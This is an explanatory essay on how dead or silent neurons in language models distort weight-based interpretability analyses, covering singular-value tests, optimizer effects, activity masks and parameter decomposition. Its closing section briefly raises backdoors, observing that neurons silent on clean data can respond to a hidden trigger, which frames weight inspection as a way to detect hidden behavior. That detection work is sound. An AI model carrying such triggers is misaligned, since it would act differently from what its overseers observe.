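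If the initial weights are unavailable, researchers can test whether the weights of a group of dead neurons look random. If a random matrix has m rows and n columns, with m larger than n, and its entries have standard deviation s, nearly all its singular values lie between s(√m − √n) and s(√m + √n). This range comes from the Marchenko–Pastur law, a result of random matrix theory.

For the dead neurons in an OPT-66B layer that is 70% dead, m is about 25,800 and n is 9,216. If their input weights were shrunken initial values, the largest singular value would be about 4.0 times the smallest. Decay doesn't change this ratio if it shrinks all weights equally. Singular values well outside this range would suggest that the neurons learned something before they died. One direction might stand out even if they learned nothing, because neurons are more likely to be born dead if their weights point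 away from the mean input.

*Small Singular Values Matter* (2024) applies the same law to whole weight matrices in BERT, Pythia and Llama-8B, treating agreement with the law as a sign of randomness and departures as a sign of learning. Some types of matrices departed strongly from the law, while others stayed close to their initialization. Where the law failed, the singular vectors overlapped considerably with the main directions of the model's activations, which supports treating departures as a sign of learning.

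A test on a whole matrix can't show why an MLP layer looks random. All its neurons may have learned little, or many may have died early while the rest learned a lot. Testing live and dead neurons separately would distinguish these cases.

### Measurements of old weights

The clearest measurements come from small image classifiers. In *Adam Induces Implicit Weight Sparsity in Rectifier Neural Networks*, Yaguchi, Suzuki and colleagues (2018) trained a network with 1,000 ReLU neurons to recognize handwritten digits and counted the neurons whose input weight vectors had shrunk to a length below 10^(−15).

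| Optimizer | L2 penalty | Neurons with near-zero weights |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | Yes | 70.0% |
| RMSprop | Yes | 65.2% |
| SGD with momentum | Yes | 0% |
| Adagrad | Yes | 0% |
| Adam | No | 0% |

Accuracy was between 98.3% and 98.5% in all five cases. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, Adam with an L2 penalty produced enough near-zero filters that 53% of the parameters could be removed. AdamW, which applies weight decay separately, produced none.

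The difference comes from how each optimizer applies the penalty. With an L2 penalty, a dead neuron's weight w has a gradient of λw. Adam's steps hardly depend on the size of the gradient, so the weight initially moves towards zero by about the learning rate at each step. If the neuron is dead from the start, a weight of 0.2 becomes tiny within a thousand steps at a learning rate of 0.001. Under AdamW with the same learning rate and λ = 0.0005, the weight would shrink by only 0.05% in that time. *On Implicit Filter Level Sparsity in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) also attributes differences in sparsity to how the L2 penalty interacts with the optimizer's update.

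Yaguchi and colleagues also show that a neuron's weights can shrink before it is completely silent. They followed 23 of the 64 filters in the first layer of the CIFAR-10 network. Under Adam, the filters' weights and the share of positions where the filters were active fell to zero together. Under SGD with momentum, both settled above zero. A very short weight vector may therefore have helped silence a neuron, rather than resulting from its death.

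In the networks trained with Adam and an L2 penalty, an analyst could recognize dead neurons by their near-zero weights. This would not work reliably in OPT-66B, because AdamW's decay would only reduce a dead neuron's initial weights by about half.

Layer-wide measurements in language models can't show what dead neurons' weights contain. Conjecture's *Basic facts about language model internals* notes that GPT-2's weights look normally distributed and suggests that they may have stayed close to their initial values, but says this needs to be measured. Conjecture's *Basic facts about language models during training* found that the distribution of MLP weights took on a heavier-tailed, logistic shape within the first few thousand steps and was stable by step 20,000. The later *Addendum basic facts about language models during training* proposes a different formula for the shape but agrees that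 it forms early.

Dead neurons could give a layer's weight distribution heavy tails even if no single neuron's weights had them. Suppose 70% of a layer's neurons are dead, their weights have half the standard deviation of the live neurons' weights, and both groups of weights are normally distributed. The layer's kurtosis, a measure of how heavy the tails are, would be 4.6, compared with 3 for a normal distribution and 4.2 for a logistic one. There is no evidence that this happened in the models Conjecture studied, but the example shows how little can be inferred about individual neurons from a layer-wide distribution.

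Ai2's *Investigating pretraining dynamics and stability with OLMo checkpoints* found that parameters shrank overall during pretraining while a few grew very large. The shrinkage could be spread across all neurons or concentrated in inactive ones. No published study appears to have compared the final weights of dead and live neurons in a pretrained language model with their initial values.

### Weight studies that include every neuron

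*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* measures both activity and weights, but doesn't filter neurons by activity when computing its weight statistics. It projects the output weights of every neuron in five GPT-2 models onto the vocabulary and reports how the kurtosis of the resulting scores changes across layers. High kurtosis means that a neuron strongly affects a few tokens and barely affects the rest.

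A neuron with random output weights would have a kurtosis of about 3, so few dead neurons would be classed as strongly affecting a small number of tokens. Dead neurons would still shift the layer's percentiles. If 20% of neurons were dead and had the lowest values, the layer's median would be only the 37.5th percentile of its live neurons. Nobody knows how large this effect is in GPT-2.

The paper's results also show the limits of two shortcuts for finding dead neurons from weights. Universal neurons, which have counterparts in separately trained models, usually have strongly negative biases, so a negative bias alone doesn't show that a neuron is dead. Universal neurons also tend to have long weight vectors, so short vectors are a better sign of inactivity, but a dead neuron that learned a lot before it died can have long vectors too.

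How often a neuron fires is also related to the cosine similarity between its input and output weights. Almost all the neurons that fired very often had input and output weights pointing in nearly opposite directions, and most of these neurons were in the first quarter of the network. Removing silent neurons could therefore shift a layer's average cosine similarity as well as make it less noisy.

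Vocabulary projection can underrate live neurons as well. One neuron in the last layer of GPT2-medium had less effect on the relative scores of tokens than any other neuron in the model. But raising its activation made the model much less certain about the next token, because the neuron's large output changed the scale of the final layer normalization.

The broadest weight-based study of individual neurons in gated models also does not filter neurons by activity. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, classified every MLP neuron in 12 models from the Gemma, Llama, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen and Yi families. They compared both of a neuron's input weight vectors with its output weights. They called the neuron "orthogonal output" if neither input vector had a cosine similarity with the output weights above 0.5 or below −0.5,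 and an input manipulator otherwise.

In Llama-3.2-3B, 25% of neurons were input manipulators, and up to 50% were in some early-middle layers. More than 80% of these were "conditional enrichment" neurons, which strengthen a direction already present in the residual stream if a separate gate condition holds.

A dead neuron with random weights would almost certainly be classified as orthogonal output, because with about 3,000 entries per vector, its cosine similarities would have a standard deviation of 0.018. If 20% of the model's neurons were such dead neurons, the 25% of all neurons classified as input manipulators would make up 31% of the live ones.

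But Gerstner and Schütze's plots suggest that such neurons are uncommon. Neurons with random weights would form a tight cluster where both cosine similarities are zero, and weight decay would not move them away from it. Gerstner and Schütze expected a cluster there and found none. This agrees with the near-zero counts of inactive neurons in gated models, although it is weak evidence about the first layer, where patterns differed widely between models. It also doesn't rule out neurons that learned something before they stopped activating.

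Gerstner and Schütze present their method's coverage of all neurons as an advantage, but they describe the method as a complement to activation-based analysis. Their case studies of six OLMo-7B neurons on 20 million tokens of text show why. One neuron's weights suggested that it suppresses the word "again". But when "again" was only weakly present in the residual stream, the gate's SiLU output was slightly negative, which reversed the sign of the neuron's activation and made it promote "again".

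### Excluding or weighting neurons by activity

The simplest remedy is to apply an activity mask before the analysis, removing neurons that never fire on the probe dataset. In the two-neuron example, this changes the singular values from 9 and 1 to 1 and 0, which matches what the layer does. Steinwart points out that analysts can remove inactive neurons from a trained network if future inputs stay within the range of the data, and the mask relies on the same condition.

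A mask that removes dead neurons would matter most in early layers. In Rnj-1, Dewulf and colleagues found that after the tenth layer, fewer than 0.1% of neurons in each layer were dead by their criteria. In the later layers, a noticeable share of neurons would have received unusually small updates despite having large activations. A mask based only on gradients or updates would therefore remove neurons that contribute to the output.

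Analysts can also weight each neuron by how often it fires. For a given input, the slope of a ReLU layer's output with respect to its input is the sum of vᵢwᵢᵀ over the neurons that are on. Averaged over a dataset, this becomes

p₁v₁w₁ᵀ + p₂v₂w₂ᵀ + … + pₙvₙwₙᵀ,

where pᵢ is the share of inputs that activate neuron i. In the example, if x₁ is equally likely to be positive or negative, the live neuron's singular value is 0.5 and the dead neuron's is 0.

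This average can hide rare neurons almost completely. The table compares it with a mask for three neurons whose contributions don't overlap.

| Neuron | Share of tokens that activate it | Singular value, unfiltered | With a mask | Weighted by firing rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 50% | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Rare | 0.001% | 9 | 9 or 0 | 0.00009 |
| Dead | 0% | 9 | 0 | 0 |

The mask keeps the rare neuron only if it fires at least once in the sample. In a sample of 100,000 independent tokens, there is a 37% chance that it never fires and the mask deletes it. Weighting by firing rate makes its contribution negligible even when it does fire.

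A bilinear layer avoids the problem because it multiplies two weighted sums of the inputs and has no activation function that could set the result to zero. A neuron with non-zero weights therefore outputs zero only when one of the sums is exactly zero. *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) uses a bilinear layer to derive input features directly from the weights. Some of the layer's weights could still go unused if they correspond to input directions that never occur in the data.

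### Decomposing parameters with data

Parameter decomposition splits a network's weights into parts and uses data to find which parts are necessary for each input. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) proposed a version with three goals. The parts should add up to the original weights, as few as possible should be necessary for any input, and each should be as simple as possible. They described scaling beyond toy models as an open challenge.

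*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) switches parts off at random to find the smallest set that matters for a given input. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) instead searches for the combinations of removals that do the most damage. If a part is unnecessary for an input, removing it should leave the output nearly unchanged even when the other removals are chosen to cause errors.

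In the two-neuron example, removing any fraction of the dead neuron's input weights leaves its pre-activation at −7 or below, so these weights are unnecessary for every input between −1 and 1. The parts must still include them, because the parts have to add up to the original network. For each weight matrix, Bushnaq and colleagues include a remainder containing whatever the other parts leave out, so a dead neuron's weights would probably end up there. Unlike a mask, this method keeps those weights available for inspection.

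A dead neuron can still complicate the decomposition. Suppose a neuron has no bias and input weights (4, −6), and its two inputs are always positive and equal. Its pre-activation is always negative, so it is dead. But if the method puts the two weights in separate parts and removes only the −6, the neuron activates. The −6 would then seem necessary, although removing the whole neuron would change nothing. Removing parts of earlier layers could also activate neurons that are dead in the intact model.

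Bushnaq and colleagues applied their method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, about a thousandth the size of OPT-66B. They report that most parts were easy to interpret, and they edited some by hand to change how the model predicts emotions. It is unclear how well the method would work on a layer where most neurons are dead.

Researchers can also use data to test singular directions. *Beyond Components* splits attention heads and MLP layers into singular directions and checks them on standard tasks, such as identifying who receives an object in a sentence. Such a test could show that a direction with a large singular value has no effect on the task, but it wouldn't cover other kinds of input.

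### The case for keeping silent neurons

An activity filter can remove a mechanism that is rare but real. Suppose x₂ in the two-neuron example is 4 on one input in a billion. The pre-activation of the supposedly dead neuron is then 3 × 4 − 10 = 2, and it outputs (6, 0), six times the live neuron's largest output on ordinary inputs. A sample of 20 million inputs would probably miss this, but the mechanism is visible in the weights. The direction with the singular value of 9 is the right one to study for that input.

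Backdoors show that a neuron that looks dead on clean data can still respond to a trigger. Bushnaq and colleagues make a related argument that approximating a network by fitting simpler functions to its activations makes it hard to predict how the network will behave on a different kind of data.

A neuron's weights show what it would do if it fired, but not whether any input can make it fire. In a layer of OPT-66B with 25,800 dead neurons, an analyst would still get a list of top tokens for each dead neuron. If random output weights produced a convincing list 1% of the time, about 258 of these neurons would seem to have a function by chance. Analysts could estimate this rate by projecting random vectors of the same length onto the vocabulary and having someone judge those lists alongside the real ones without knowing which are random.

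A silent neuron's history would help an analyst decide whether it is worth studying. If its weights are just their initial values shrunk by decay, it can't contain anything learned, even if an unusual input activates it. If the weights changed substantially before it fell silent, it may contain a mechanism that was once useful. The analyst could then search for inputs that activate it, starting with text that activated it at earlier checkpoints.

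Whether to filter out silent neurons also depends on the purpose of the analysis. If the goal is to describe how a layer processes ordinary text, keeping thousands of dead neurons is the greater risk, because they can change averages and singular values. But an analyst searching for hidden behavior could lose the evidence by deleting a single silent neuron. Running the analysis with and without silent neurons would show how much the conclusions depend on them, but no one seems to have published such a comparison for a layer with many dead neurons.
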